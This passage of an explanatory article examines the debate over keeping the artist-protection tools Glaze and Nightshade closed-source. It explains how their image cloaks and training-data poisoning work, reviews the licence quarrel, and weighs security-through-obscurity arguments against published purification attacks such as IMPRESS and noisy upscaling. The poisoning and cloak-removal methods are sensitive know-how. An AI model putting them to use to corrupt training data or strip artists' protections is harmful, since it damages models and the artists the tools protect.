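# The debate over keeping Glaze and Nightshade closed-source

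## What Glaze and Nightshade do, and which parts are secret

Glaze and Nightshade are free programs that make small changes to digital images so that AI image generators learn the wrong thing from them. Artists run the programs on their own work before posting it online. Glaze is meant to stop a model from copying an artist's style, while Nightshade corrupts what a model learns about ordinary concepts such as "dog". Both come from the SAND Lab, a computer science group at the University of Chicago led by professors Ben Zhao and Heather Zheng. People have downloaded the two programs more than 13 million times, according to the University of Chicago's *Unmasking AI Music*. The lab has described its methods in academic papers but has not released the source code, the human-readable text that the programs are built from. Security researchers and artists disagree about whether that secrecy protects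 anyone.

Shawn Shan, a doctoral student in the lab when the work began, is first author of both papers and one of three developers of the Nightshade program. Zhao leads the team and makes most of its public statements. The project started with a request from artists. Shan (2023), in slides for the USENIX Security conference, dated their first approach to September 2022, around the time of the Concept Art Association's online town hall. MIT Technology Review named Shan its Innovator of the Year for 2024, and he submitted his dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, in August 2025.

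### Style mimicry and the cloak

Style mimicry means using an image model to produce new pictures in a particular artist's style. For a famous artist, typing the name into the prompt may be enough, because the model's original training included many of that artist's pictures labelled with the name. Mimicking a less famous artist requires fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that as few as 20 pictures are enough and that the training took 18 minutes on average on a cheap graphics card. In the first well-known case, a Reddit user fine-tuned a model on the work of the American artist Hollie Mengert and posted the result for anyone to use.

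Glaze makes a small computed change to an image, called a cloak, that targets the feature extraction step in training an image model. In this step, a feature extractor turns each training picture into a list of numbers (its features) that record objects, layout, colour and style together. A generator then learns to produce features, rather than pixels, that fit a caption, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Two images can look the same to a person but have quite different features, so a cloak can change an image's features substantially while barely changing how it looks.

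The lab's 2020 program Fawkes used a similar trick against facial recognition, but its method failed on image generators. The features in a face recogniser mostly describe identity, so a change that shifts them at all tends to help. An image generator has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so a cloak that shifts all of them mostly alters shapes and positions that have nothing to do with style. No one has a mathematical definition of style that would pick out the right features in advance. Shan and colleagues instead made a second picture that differs from the first mainly in style, and used the comparison to guide the cloak. Zhao, in the University of Chicago's *UChicago Scientists Develop New Tool to Protect Artists from AI Mimicry*, called this "letting the model teach us" which parts of an image carry the style.

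Glaze first chooses a target style, T. It takes a public collection of styles (1,119 in the paper's experiments) and computes the average position in feature space of each style and of the user's own art. It keeps the styles whose distance from the user's art falls between the 50th and 75th percentiles, then picks one at random. A target that is too close would be useless because, for example, Impressionism pushed towards Fauvism might look much the same to an untrained eye. Because the pick is random, someone who knows the whole procedure still does not know which T was chosen for a given artist.

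Next, a style-transfer model repaints the artwork in style T while keeping its subject and composition. Stable Diffusion, the open image model that most mimics use, can do this job as well. Then comes the search for the cloak itself:

$$\min_{\delta_x} \; \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\; \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_x| < p$$

Here $x$ is the original artwork, $\delta_x$ is the cloak, the change Glaze adds to it, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the repainted version. $\Phi$ is the feature extractor, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the distance between two sets of features. $|\delta_x|$ measures how noticeable the change is to a viewer, and $p$ is the most the artist will tolerate. Glaze looks for the change that brings the cloaked artwork's features as close as possible to those of the repainted version, while keeping the artwork looking like the original.

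For visibility the team used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a measure of how different two images look to people. A hard limit is awkward to search under, so the implementation turns it into a penalty:

$$\min_{\delta_x} \; \big\lVert \Phi(\Omega(x,T)) - \Phi(x+\delta_x) \big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha \cdot \max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x) - p,\; 0\big)$$

The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the limit and grows once it exceeds it; $\alpha$ sets how heavily the excess counts. In the experiments, $p$ was 0.05 and the search ran for 500 steps, which took a little over a minute per picture on a good graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

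The features only need to shift part of the way to the target. Image models interpolate, so a partial shift teaches the model a blend of two styles, such as Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes in a realist portrait, and that is enough to make the forgery fail. Glaze works by interfering with fine-tuning on new pictures, which limits what it can protect. The Glaze Project, as the team calls itself, warns on its website that Glaze does little or nothing for styles that a base model already knows, including Van Gogh's.

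### How Nightshade differs

Nightshade is meant to make a model draw the wrong thing for a given word. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that a model may learn from billions of images, but only a small share of them concern any one concept. Earlier poisoning attacks needed bad samples amounting to nearly a fifth of the training set, but an attack on a single concept has far fewer good samples to outweigh. According to DailyAI's summary of the method, an attacker who wants to poison "dog" first generates images of something unrelated, such as cats, which the team calls anchor images. A search much like the one in Glaze then alters real pictures of dogs until their features resemble those of the cats. People still see dogs, and the captions still read "dog", so a model that trains on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when asked for dogs. The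 purpose is deterrence more than personal protection. Shan told Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*, that artists cannot stop a big company from taking their data but can make taking it harmful to the model. Nightshade does not hide an artist's style, and the team recommends that artists at risk of mimicry use Glaze as well.

### Releases, and a quarrel over a licence

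The beta of Glaze came out in March 2023. Thacker (2023), in *Glaze protects artists' images from 'unethical AI models'*, reported that version 1.0, released in June, reworked the core algorithm to put changes where people would notice them less. Dates for Nightshade come from the Glaze Project's *Download Nightshade* (2024). Softpedia's *Glaze Changelog* (2024) has an entry for 15 April 2024 that matches the description of Glaze 2 but has an older version number.

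| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Glaze beta | First public version |
| June 2023 | Glaze 1.0 | Reworked core algorithm, less visible cloaks |
| August 2023 | WebGlaze | Browser version on rented servers, by invitation |
| January 2024 | Nightshade 1.0 | First public version |
| February 2024 | Glaze 1.1.1 | Fix for a bug that left extra visible marks |
| April 2024 | Nightshade 1.0.2 | Fix for Macs with Apple's own chips |
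| April 2024 | Glaze 2 | Stronger protection, including against the newer model Stable Diffusion XL; faster |
| After June 2024 | Glaze 2.1 | Changes to resist a newly published attack |
| Current in November 2026 | Glaze 2.2 | Windows version for newer Nvidia graphics cards |

In March 2023, critics said that the beta contained code under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone reuse code on the condition that programs derived from it are open too. Some of them argued that because the beta was a single executable file, the team had to release the source code for the whole program, including the cloaking code. The team announced a rewritten front end, the part of the program that users see and click on. Such a rewrite removes the borrowed code from later versions and lets the rest stay closed. It does not resolve the complaint about earlier copies, because the GPL's conditions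 apply to each copy that a developer distributes.

The team later documented its licensing more carefully. On Nightshade's download page, it links to the licences of the packages included in the program and states that it used a commercial licence for PyQt, a toolkit for building windows and buttons. PyQt's maker offers it under either the GPL or a paid licence that doesn't require publishing source code, so a closed-source program needs the paid one.

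### What anyone can inspect

A good deal of the system is in the open:

- The two papers set out the algorithms. The Glaze paper includes the formulas above, the rule for choosing a target style and the settings of the experiments.
- The programs are free to download as binaries, the runnable files that a computer executes.
- Much of the underlying machinery is public. The Glaze paper names Stable Diffusion as a source of both the feature extractor and the style transfer. The Glaze Project's *Nightshade Software User Guide* explains that Nightshade uses the same pretrained models as Glaze and downloads them on installation if they are missing.
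- The team has published results of its own tests, including some against adaptive attacks (attacks that someone designs against a particular defence, using what is known about how it works), and has posted comments on two attacks by outsiders.

The source code of both programs is not public, and neither are the exact parameters of the versions that artists run. The paper's $p = 0.05$ is a setting from an experiment, while users of the program move sliders for "Intensity" and "Render Quality", and only the code would show precisely how each position affects the search. The project's list of publications has one paper on Glaze, from August 2023, and an extended version of it. Glaze 2 and 2.1 came later, with only brief public descriptions of what changed, so someone who reads the paper today learns the principle of Glaze 2.2 but cannot be sure of its details.

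Security researchers would call this black-box access, meaning that people can run the programs and see the output but cannot read the code or the parameters. White-box access would include both. Glaze runs on the user's own computer and contacts the lab's servers only to check for updates, so an attacker can run any number of pictures through it and collect each original alongside its cloaked version, without the lab monitoring or limiting this. WebGlaze is more restricted because it runs on the team's servers and only invited artists can use it. An attacker also has white-box access to Stable Diffusion, a model Glaze is meant to disrupt, because its code and weights are public. In their paper, Shan and colleagues assumed that the mimic has the model's weights, plenty of computing power and knowledge that Glaze exists.

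The Nightshade program that artists download is not open source, although VentureBeat's *Glaze 2 new version of anti-AI scraping tool for artists launches* called Nightshade an "open source program". VentureBeat's *Nightshade, the free tool that poisons AI models, is now available* had reported at the program's release that its licence forbids users to modify the source code or use the software commercially. Open-source licences by definition permit both.

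The lab has not always kept its code secret. The code of Fawkes has been on GitHub, under Shan's account, since 2020. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists it under the BSD 3-Clause licence, which lets anyone reuse and change the code with few conditions. The GitHub version is a command-line tool, and in its documentation the SANDLab describes the code as intended for personal privacy protection or academic research. The lab's website also offers Fawkes as an ordinary application for Mac and Windows. Researchers can therefore read the cloaking code in Fawkes, while people who download Glaze or Nightshade get only the application.

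Zhao says on the project's website that the lab made Glaze "free for anyone to use, but not open source" in order to make adaptive attacks harder. The statement was still there in July 2026. On 25 December 2025 the Glaze Project announced ETCH (Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity), a nonprofit that Zhao and Zheng founded and that is now a public charity. ETCH funds research and works with creative communities, and Zhao told the University of Chicago that its goal is to make AI efforts "transparent, accountable, and equitable". The university's description of ETCH's work includes no plan to release the code of Glaze or Nightshade. In November 2026 the Glaze Project was still offering Glaze 2.2 as a program to download.

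## The team's case for withholding the code

Zhao writes on the Glaze Project website that the team withholds the code "so as to raise the bar for adaptive attacks". He gives this reason in a single clause, in a paragraph about the project having no business model, and does not expand on it there. The rest of the argument has to come from what he and Shan have said about how the tools protect artists.

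When Glaze came out in March 2023, Zhao told TechCrunch that the aim was to "raise the bar so high" that would-be mimics would find something easier to do. He was talking about the computing power needed to clean each picture, not about source code. He expected this requirement to deter home users more than AI companies. He relied on shame to deter the companies, since a firm that removed artists' protections would clearly be in the wrong.

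Shan similarly argues in his dissertation that the tools introduce "friction" and change an attacker's incentives, even though a sophisticated attacker can get around them. But the stated case for secrecy comes from Zhao. Shan does not mention source code in the dissertation's sections on releasing Glaze and Nightshade, in his slides for the USENIX talk, or in his interviews with Keegan and for ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work*. In the slides, Shan and colleagues list two risks they considered before releasing Glaze: people might misunderstand it, and it was not future-proof.

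In October 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that the team was making Nightshade open source, which would let others make their own versions. Zhao thought this would make the tool more powerful. That makes some sense for a poisoning tool, because a company filtering its training data would have to catch many variants instead of one. But when the team released Nightshade three months later, it was closed-source.

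Put together, the argument for secrecy has four premises:

1. People who attack Glaze adapt their methods to what they know about it.
2. They would learn more from the source code than they can from the papers.
3. Working without the code delays some attackers and puts others off.
4. A delay is worth having, because artists need protection while the law catches up.

### What attackers would learn from the code

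Attackers adapt, and Zhao told TechCrunch that in machine learning attacks are almost always easier than defences. But the first attacks on Glaze used methods that had little to do with how it works. Shan describes the two most serious attempts from the first three months. One used PEZ, a technique that works backwards from a single picture to a text prompt for imitating it. The other repeatedly applied a smoothing filter to the picture to remove the cloak. Neither needed the source code, and both failed in the team's tests.

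A more careful attacker would get something from the code, such as the exact settings of Glaze 2.2 and the changes since the 2023 paper. The team learned in 2024 that a paper can leave out details that matter. Researchers in Zurich had sent it their paper on noisy upscaling, an attack that adds noise to a cloaked picture and has a diffusion model redraw it, and the team wrote its own version to test. When the researchers later shared their code, it produced better images than the team's version, as the Glaze Project acknowledged in an update. Even a skilled attacker rebuilding Glaze from its paper could likewise end up with a weaker copy.

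However, an attacker can run Glaze itself instead of rebuilding it. At the speed Shan reports, one good graphics card could cloak 10,000 pictures in a little over eight days. The attacker could then train a model on the original and cloaked pairs to undo the change. LightShed, a tool that detects and removes Nightshade's changes, learned their characteristics from publicly available examples.

The team's own tests also weaken the case for secrecy. In the Glaze experiments, Shan assumed that the mimic knew the algorithm and had the same feature extractor. Artists then compared the mimicked pictures with the originals, and about 93% rated the protection "successful" or "very successful" when the mimic tried no countermeasure. The share stayed above 85% when the mimic added noise or compression and then cleaned up the output, and above 88% against robust training, in which the mimic runs pictures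 through Glaze and trains the model on them to reduce the cloaks' effect.

If those figures are right, an attacker who knows the whole method still usually fails, so hiding the code adds little protection. But the tests may have overstated how well Glaze works, and if they did, secrecy matters more. Artists counted the protection as successful when the mimicked picture was merely of poor quality, so an attack that produced cleaner pictures could succeed much more often.

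Knowing more about how Nightshade works might help a company filter out poisoned images. Shan tested a filter that checks whether captions match their images. It caught 47% of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones, and he notes that a company might do better by customising the filter. The company would then want to know which image model Nightshade uses to compute its changes. The source code would show this, but so might the pretrained models that Nightshade downloads.

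The Glaze Project says that an attacker needs to know the "dimension" a cloak works in, which differs from one artwork to the next. Part of this variation comes from the random target style, which the source code would not reveal. The target style works somewhat like a key, the one thing that has to stay secret under Kerckhoffs's principle. However, an attacker with the feature extractor might still be able to guess the target from a cloaked picture's features.

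### Whether a downloaded program can keep its secrets

Zhao presents Glaze's ability to run offline as a privacy feature, because the team never receives anyone's art. Running offline also means the whole method has to be on the user's computer.

Reverse engineering means working out how a program functions from its binary. A decompiler turns the binary into rough source code, usually without the original comments and often without the names. A debugger can pause the program and show what is in memory, such as the feature extractor's weights or the limit for a given slider position. Nightshade's window toolkit, PyQt, is for Python programs, which many developers package in a form that is fairly easy to turn back into readable code. Developers can slow reverse engineering by scrambling the code or compiling it more thoroughly, but whoever controls the computer can still watch each step the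 program runs.

AI agents have made reverse engineering easier. Much of the labour used to be guessing what thousands of unnamed functions do and checking each guess, which took a specialist. An agent can now do a lot of that unattended. It can also write a new implementation from the formulas in the Glaze paper and compare its results with the real program's. Withholding the source code therefore probably delays attackers less in 2026 than it did in 2023, though this doesn't mean that anyone has reverse-engineered Glaze.

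The team could hide the method better by offering only WebGlaze, the browser version. But it would then have to pay for everyone's computing, and artists would have to upload their unprotected originals. Attackers who got an invitation could still collect pairs of original and protected pictures, though more slowly.

### What a delay is worth

Secrecy makes an attack harder to develop, but someone has to develop it only once. After that, a home user can download the finished script. The cost per picture that Zhao described to TechCrunch depends on how much computing the attack needs, and hiding Glaze's code does not change that. So secrecy mainly delays a skilled person from publishing a working attack.

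Zhao and Shan want that time so the law can catch up. The Glaze Project says it hopes to protect artists while legal and regulatory efforts take hold, and Shan warns in his dissertation that these efforts can take years and mostly apply only within national borders. Nearly three and a half years after Glaze came out, the law on training was still unclear. Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reported that AI scrapers had targeted Cara, the photographer Zhang Jingna's social platform for artists, three times in August, even though it had tags telling AI companies not to scrape it. Artists evidently still need stronger protection than tags, but a delay of a few months covers only a small part of the wait for the law.

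A harder problem is that the artist has to move first. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) made this objection to Fawkes, the lab's earlier tool, in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*. People alter a photo once, before posting it, and it must then fool every future model, including models from developers who have studied the tool. Developers can adapt to the alteration, but users can't change the copies developers already have. A developer can even store the photos and wait for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that black-box access to Fawkes was enough for a deliberate attack, so its public source code was not essential to breaking it.

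Shan accepts that Glaze has the same weakness, and that a future countermeasure could leave previously protected art vulnerable. He argues that Glaze holds up better than Fawkes against robust training, because a weakened cloak can still spoil a generated picture even if it no longer changes which name a face recogniser picks. This may make attacks harder, but artists still can't change copies that other people have saved.

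Suppose an artist posts 10 cloaked works a month, and someone publishes a working attack in month 6 if the code is public, or in month 15 if the code stays secret. Secrecy delays mimicry by nine months, which could mean nine more months of commissions for an artist who lives on them. But the later attack works on all 150 pictures posted by then, compared with 60 for the earlier one.

The other 90 pictures count against secrecy if the artist would have posted less after learning that Glaze no longer worked, or if the team would have used the early attack to strengthen later cloaks. If the artist would have kept posting in the same way after month 6, all 150 would be vulnerable by month 15 in either case, and mimicry would have started sooner without secrecy. The total also matters less than it seems to, because a mimic needs only about 20 pictures, which the artist has posted by the end of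 month 2.

Even if the team fixes Glaze as soon as the attack appears, the artist's older pictures remain vulnerable. In Shan's tests, 87% of artists still rated the protection successful when only a quarter of the pictures the mimic trained on were cloaked. An artist who has 60 vulnerable pictures and posts ten a month would need two months to add the 20 cloaked ones that make up a quarter. An artist with 150 would need 50 cloaked pictures, which would take five months. The new pictures help only if the mimic trains on old and new work together, and Shan acknowledges that someone mimicking an established artist can use the older work alone.

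How much this matters depends on the artist. More than 81% of the artists Shan surveyed said their style had changed over their career, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their old styles. For that half, some of the vulnerable work may no longer matter by the time an attack is developed.

Counting from its beta, Glaze lasted about 15 months before noisy upscaling became public in June 2024, excluding an earlier attack whose methods the team disputes. That fits Zhao's remark to TechCrunch that countermeasures have tended to take a year or more. But nobody knows when the attack would have come if the code had been public. Noisy upscaling doesn't depend on the details of Glaze's code, so secrecy may have done almost nothing to delay it.

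The team responds to the first-mover problem by describing security as "an ongoing battle". In its response to the Zurich researchers, the Glaze Project compared its tools to anti-virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they aren't future-proof. It released Glaze 2.1 to better resist the researchers' attack and said that artists would re-glaze their images as needed. Shan made the same firewall comparison to ABC News and added that artists shouldn't "blindly trust" the tools to solve all their problems.

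The comparison with spam filters works well for new pictures and less well for old ones. An improved spam filter catches more of the messages that arrive later, and the ones it missed earlier usually do little further harm. An artist can re-glaze an old picture and replace the version on their own page, which helps against mimics who download it later, but this doesn't change the copies that other people have already saved.

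Imperfect protection can still be worth having, because many mimics are casual users and some will give up if their first attempt comes out badly. That is a good reason to give artists the program, but it doesn't explain why the code should stay secret. Other software that defends against attackers who keep adapting includes both open and closed examples. The spam filter SpamAssassin and the anti-virus scanner ClamAV are open source, while Google keeps the details of Gmail's spam filter private.

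## The critics' case that secrecy is the wrong defence

Security researchers normally use the phrase "security through obscurity" to criticise relying on the secrecy of a system's design to keep it safe. Zhao is open to this criticism because he withholds the Glaze code in the hope that attackers will have a harder time if they can't read it.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) traces the rule against relying on secrecy to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy should be able to steal it "without causing trouble". The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The reason is partly practical. An army has to show its cipher machine to everyone who builds, repairs or operates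 it, and a single captured machine permanently reveals the design. A key is short, few people need to know it, and the army can change it quickly.

Hall and colleagues give two reasons why the field came to distrust secret designs. People who depend on a hidden design tend to overestimate their safety, and secrecy indirectly weakens systems because fewer people look for flaws and other designers can't learn from those that are found. The cipher AES, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, has a public design. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and co-author of the Zurich paper on noisy upscaling, explained in Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind* that nobody has a general proof that AES is secure. Cryptographers trust it because the best people in the field have tried to break it for about 25 years and failed. He thought defences in machine learning might mature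 the same way, though less easily, because a model has to be useful as well as hard to attack. Glaze faces a similar constraint, since a cloak has to leave the picture looking right.

The principle does not require anyone to publish everything. The objection is to relying on secrecy as the main protection. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can help when a developer has already built in the best protections available, because attackers must first work out what they are facing. Zhao claims only that secrecy makes attacks harder, which could fall within this exception, depending on how much protection would remain if the code were public.

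### What would count as the key

A good cryptographic key is hard to guess and easy to replace. The closest thing Glaze has to a key is its randomly chosen target style, which is far easier to guess than a cipher's key. The selection rule in the 2023 paper leaves only about 280 candidate styles, equivalent to a key of about 8 bits. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities.

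An attacker with the code could take unprotected pictures in a similar style, cloak one towards each of the 280 targets, and see which result's features most resemble those of the artist's posts. At the speed the paper reports, the cloaking would take less than six hours on one good graphics card. The comparison might not give a clear answer, but if it did, it would reveal the target for all of that artist's pictures, because the published method picks one target per artist. Glaze 2.2 may choose targets differently.

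The team also points out that the hidden change differs for each artwork, because the cloak depends on the picture as well as the target. This rules out the crudest attack, which would be to work out one pattern and subtract it from every image. Publishing the code wouldn't make that attack possible, because recomputing a cloak exactly requires the uncloaked original, which the code doesn't contain. An attacker who already had the original would have no need to remove the cloak.

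However, an attacker only needs to recover the original approximately, because a model can still learn the style from a picture that is nearly right. By contrast, decrypting with an AES key that is wrong by one bit produces gibberish. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed effectively removed Nightshade's changes, even though Nightshade also computes them separately for each picture. So this variation didn't protect the pictures as a secret key would, but Glaze's cloaks are different and might be harder to learn.

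More fundamentally, a cipher hides a message from everyone without the key, but a cloaked picture has to show its style to every human viewer. No choice of key can hide that style from a future model that processes pictures more as people do. Glaze can only make the style harder to copy. In *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini compared this kind of protection to encrypting with a 70-bit key, which is better than nothing but only delays someone who really wants the data.

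The variation between artworks is therefore a poor reason for keeping the code secret, because most of whatever protection it gives would remain if anyone could read the program.

### Whether open code gets fixed sooner

Hall and colleagues argue for letting outsiders inspect AI systems. They cite Linus's law, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and practices that grew out of it, such as paying strangers to report flaws. Their argument is about AI transparency in general, so applying it to Glaze takes some care.

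Defences meant to stop altered images from fooling a classifier offer a close parallel. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) found a bug in the code that developers had used to evaluate one such defence, which a leading security conference had accepted. Changing one line cut the model's accuracy under attack to zero. He demonstrated the break in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, using the developers' own notebook. The reviewers had missed the bug, and it might have taken much longer to find without that code.

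That bug was in the test code, not in the defence. Glaze's equivalent test code would be the scripts that fine-tune a model on cloaked pictures, generate the forgeries and score them. The Glaze team shared its fine-tuning script with the Zurich researchers, who traced part of a disagreement over results to small differences between that script and their own. Publishing all the test scripts would let outsiders check the team's figures without seeing how the current program computes a cloak.

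The best reply is that publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it. Hall and colleagues themselves cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's caveat that open source improves security only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly. The Glaze team is small, and it made at least one repair with the code closed. Hönig, Rando and colleagues say in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024) that they told the developers about their attacks before publishing, and that the team responded with Glaze 2.1.

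Fixing a flaw quickly is also worth less here than in most software, because an update can't change copies that other people have already saved. The greater benefit of finding a flaw early may be that artists who learn of it can decide to stop posting.

### What artists are owed

Artists can make that decision only if they have reliable evidence. Hönig and colleagues say that Glaze and similar tools give artists "a false sense of security". On Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini said this could harm cautious artists who would otherwise keep their work offline and post it only because they trust the tool. If image models change a year and a half later and the protection stops working, those artists are worse off than if the tool had never existed. Artists who would post their work anyway lose nothing by protecting it first. Carlini still thought that people should use such tools, as long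 as they understood what they were getting.

ETH Zurich's SPY Lab criticised the team more sharply in its post "Glazing over security" on 27 June 2024. The lab wrote in the summary that the team's actions "may not be in the best interest of their users". That same month, Carlini published "Why I Attack", an essay on his motives for security research, according to the show notes for Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*.

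Carlini's worry about cautious artists would apply equally to an open-source tool that failed. Secrecy matters here because it affects who controls the evidence. In the original evaluation, the team chose the artists, the training setup, the countermeasures and the definition of success. An artist deciding whether to post has good reason to want figures from someone with no stake in the answer, measured on the version and slider settings the artist uses.

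In the team's defence, it doesn't control all the evidence. Anyone can download Glaze and test it, and outsiders have done so. The Glaze Project has also posted results for noisy upscaling, including tests with the attackers' own code, and it acknowledges that the attack's impact varies quite a bit between styles and artists. Very few artists could judge a cloaking algorithm by reading its source code anyway. Hall and colleagues counter that most people don't understand encryption either, but they benefit from institutions that check it for them. That is a good argument for outside checking, but it doesn't show that the whole public needs the code.

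### Who bears the burden

The third argument is that secrecy does little to stop determined attackers and mostly hinders honest testers. Hall and colleagues argue that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has published an attack, so hiding the system doesn't stop a malicious person from finding it. For example, Hönig and colleagues had no source code for Glaze when they tested it for the Zurich paper, so they ran the Windows program as a black box. Their most successful methods needed no knowledge of how it worked inside.

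A mimic only needs one artist's style to come out well enough and can keep trying until it does, but a tester who wants to give artists useful advice has to cover many styles and settings and describe the work so that others can repeat it. If the protection fails, the tester should also find out whether the cause is the method itself, a bug in the program or an unlucky setting, which are hard to tell apart from the output alone.

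But Carlini's account of his own work partly supports Zhao. He said on Security Cryptography Whatever that papers on machine learning defences often describe something quite different from what their developers built, so reading the paper can be almost harmful, and he looks at the implementation instead. If code is that useful to someone who breaks defences for a living, it would be useful to a hostile expert too. Secrecy probably slows some attackers down, but it protects least against general-purpose methods like noisy upscaling, which are also the methods a casual mimic is most likely to use.

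### Krita and Linux

Closed code has a practical drawback even if it makes no difference to security. Many digital artists use Krita, a free, open-source painting program. If Glaze's code were open under a compatible licence, Krita's developers could add a "cloak on export" button, so that artists wouldn't have to save a picture, open it in Glaze and wait for a second copy. They can't build the closed program into Krita, which is under the GPL, the licence at issue in the quarrel over the Glaze beta. At most, someone could write a plugin that starts Glaze as a separate program, if the Glaze team provided a way to control it.

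Linux users have a similar problem. The team has built its programs for Windows and Mac. Volunteers often adapt open-source programs for Linux when the original developers don't have time, but they can't adapt these without the source code. WebGlaze avoids the problem by running in a browser, but artists need an invitation to use it.

The team could reasonably worry about unofficial copies. Some Linux distributions keep the same version of a program for years, and an artist using an old Glaze could post hundreds of pictures with weak cloaks before noticing. A volunteer might also lower the default strength to make the program faster. The team could solve much of this by publishing a Linux binary and a documented way for other programs to call it, without releasing source code.

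### Full release, private access or an audit

Glaze could be opened in at least three ways, and Zhao's argument applies very differently to each, though critics tend to treat opening it as a single decision.

Full public release would let anyone read the source code, and an open licence would also let people change it and build on it. This is the only one of the three options that would let Krita's developers and Linux volunteers do the work themselves. It is also the one Zhao's argument applies to, because attackers would get the code and the team could never take it back. Releasing a version only once it is out of date would reduce the risk to new pictures, but it wouldn't help pictures that artists had already cloaked with that version.

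Private access would mean giving the code to selected researchers who agree not to share it. Would-be mimics would learn nothing directly, so Zhao's argument is much weaker here. It still has some force, because code can leak and the researchers best qualified to examine Glaze are also the most likely to publish an attack on it. The usual answer in security research is coordinated disclosure, which Hall and colleagues describe as telling the developer first and the public after a delay, to allow time for a fix. The Zurich researchers had already told the Glaze team about their attacks before publishing, so requiring this in return for code would add little burden. The team would have to choose researchers fairly, because critics would have little reason to trust the results if only friendly researchers had access.

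In an independent audit, an outside group would examine the code under a confidentiality agreement, test the current program against an agreed set of attacks and publish its findings. The code would stay private, so the argument that secrecy makes attacks harder is hardly a reason to oppose an audit. The findings might show attackers which methods work best, but any honest evaluation, including the team's own, carries the same risk. An audit would give artists the independent evidence called for in the second argument, but it would not help Krita. The main obstacles are that someone would have to pay the auditors and that audits would need to be repeated, since the results for Glaze 2.2 would reveal little about a later version with a reworked algorithm.

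## What researchers found when they tested the tools without the code

The Glaze team, which had full access to the code, produced the first figures on how well the program works. More than 85% of the artists it surveyed rated the protection successful, even against countermeasures. Outsiders have been checking those figures since 2023, mostly by running the program and examining its output.

In an early challenge to Glaze, Spawning, a company that helps artists opt out of AI training, reported in *We tested Glaze art cloaking* that it had bypassed the tool in less than an hour. The company cloaked eight works by Salvador Dalí at the default settings, applied a removal process it did not describe, and fine-tuned one model on the cloaked pictures and another on the cleaned ones. It then asked each model for a painting of a clock, without naming Dalí, and judged the results by eye. Spawning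 thought even the model trained on cloaked pictures had captured his style.

Dalí was a poor choice for this test because the base model had almost certainly learned from his work already, and Glaze does little to protect styles a model has already learned. Leaving his name out of the prompt doesn't undo that training. Spawning sent its findings to the developers, who don't appear to have answered in public.

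### IMPRESS and the argument about measurement

Bochuan Cao and colleagues presented IMPRESS at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2023. It was the first purification method aimed specifically at style protection. Purification means processing a protected image to remove or weaken its protective changes. Cao's team noticed that an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it, alters a protected picture more than a clean one. IMPRESS therefore searches for a small further change that lets the autoencoder rebuild the picture more accurately, in the hope that this brings the picture's features back to those of the original.

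Cao's team gave the Glaze developers its code before publication. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran it and raised three objections:

- Cao's team had concentrated on famous historical artists such as Monet and Van Gogh, whom the base models already knew. When Shan and Wu's group tried two working artists, Karla Ortiz and Kim Van Deun, the forgeries had many visible flaws.
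- Cao's team had measured success with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, by checking whether it assigned a forgery to the right genre. A badly damaged cubist picture still counts as cubist, so this says little about whether the forgery is any good.
- The process blurred pictures and removed texture even when they had no cloak to begin with.

The objection about CLIP is sound, although the original Glaze evaluation also used CLIP measures. The team says it stopped using them with version 1.1, in October 2023. The team's evidence on working artists is weaker because it consists of sample pictures with no ratings. Shan and colleagues also don't say whether Cao's team made its cloaked pictures with the Glaze program or with a version rebuilt from the paper, which might have been easier to defeat.

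### The Zurich study

Hönig and colleagues designed their 2024 study with these objections in mind. They used people instead of CLIP to judge the results, and they chose five contemporary artists as well as five historical ones. They tested Glaze alongside Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, two protection tools whose code is public. They used the Windows program for Glaze, version 1.1.1, because its authors "were unable to share" the code. They set all three tools to their strongest protection.

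For each artist, the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated images for 10 prompts. They paired each image with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five annotators from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for hiring people to do small online tasks, compared each pair. In one set of comparisons, annotators chose the image with higher quality, and in another, they chose the one that better fitted the artist's style.

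That gives 50 judgments per artist on each question. The success rate is the share of judgments that favoured the image made from protected art. A rate of 50% would mean that annotators couldn't tell the two images apart and the protection had achieved nothing. A rate near 0% would mean that the protection nearly always spoiled the forgery.

Glaze did worse than expected even before the researchers tried to defeat it. They reported a 30% success rate for ordinary fine-tuning on cloaked pictures, and their detailed results give an average of 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style. The Glaze team's own evaluation implies a rate of at most 10%. An annotator should prefer the forgery from protected art only if mimicry succeeded with the protected pictures or failed with the unprotected ones, which happened 6% and 4% of the time in that evaluation.

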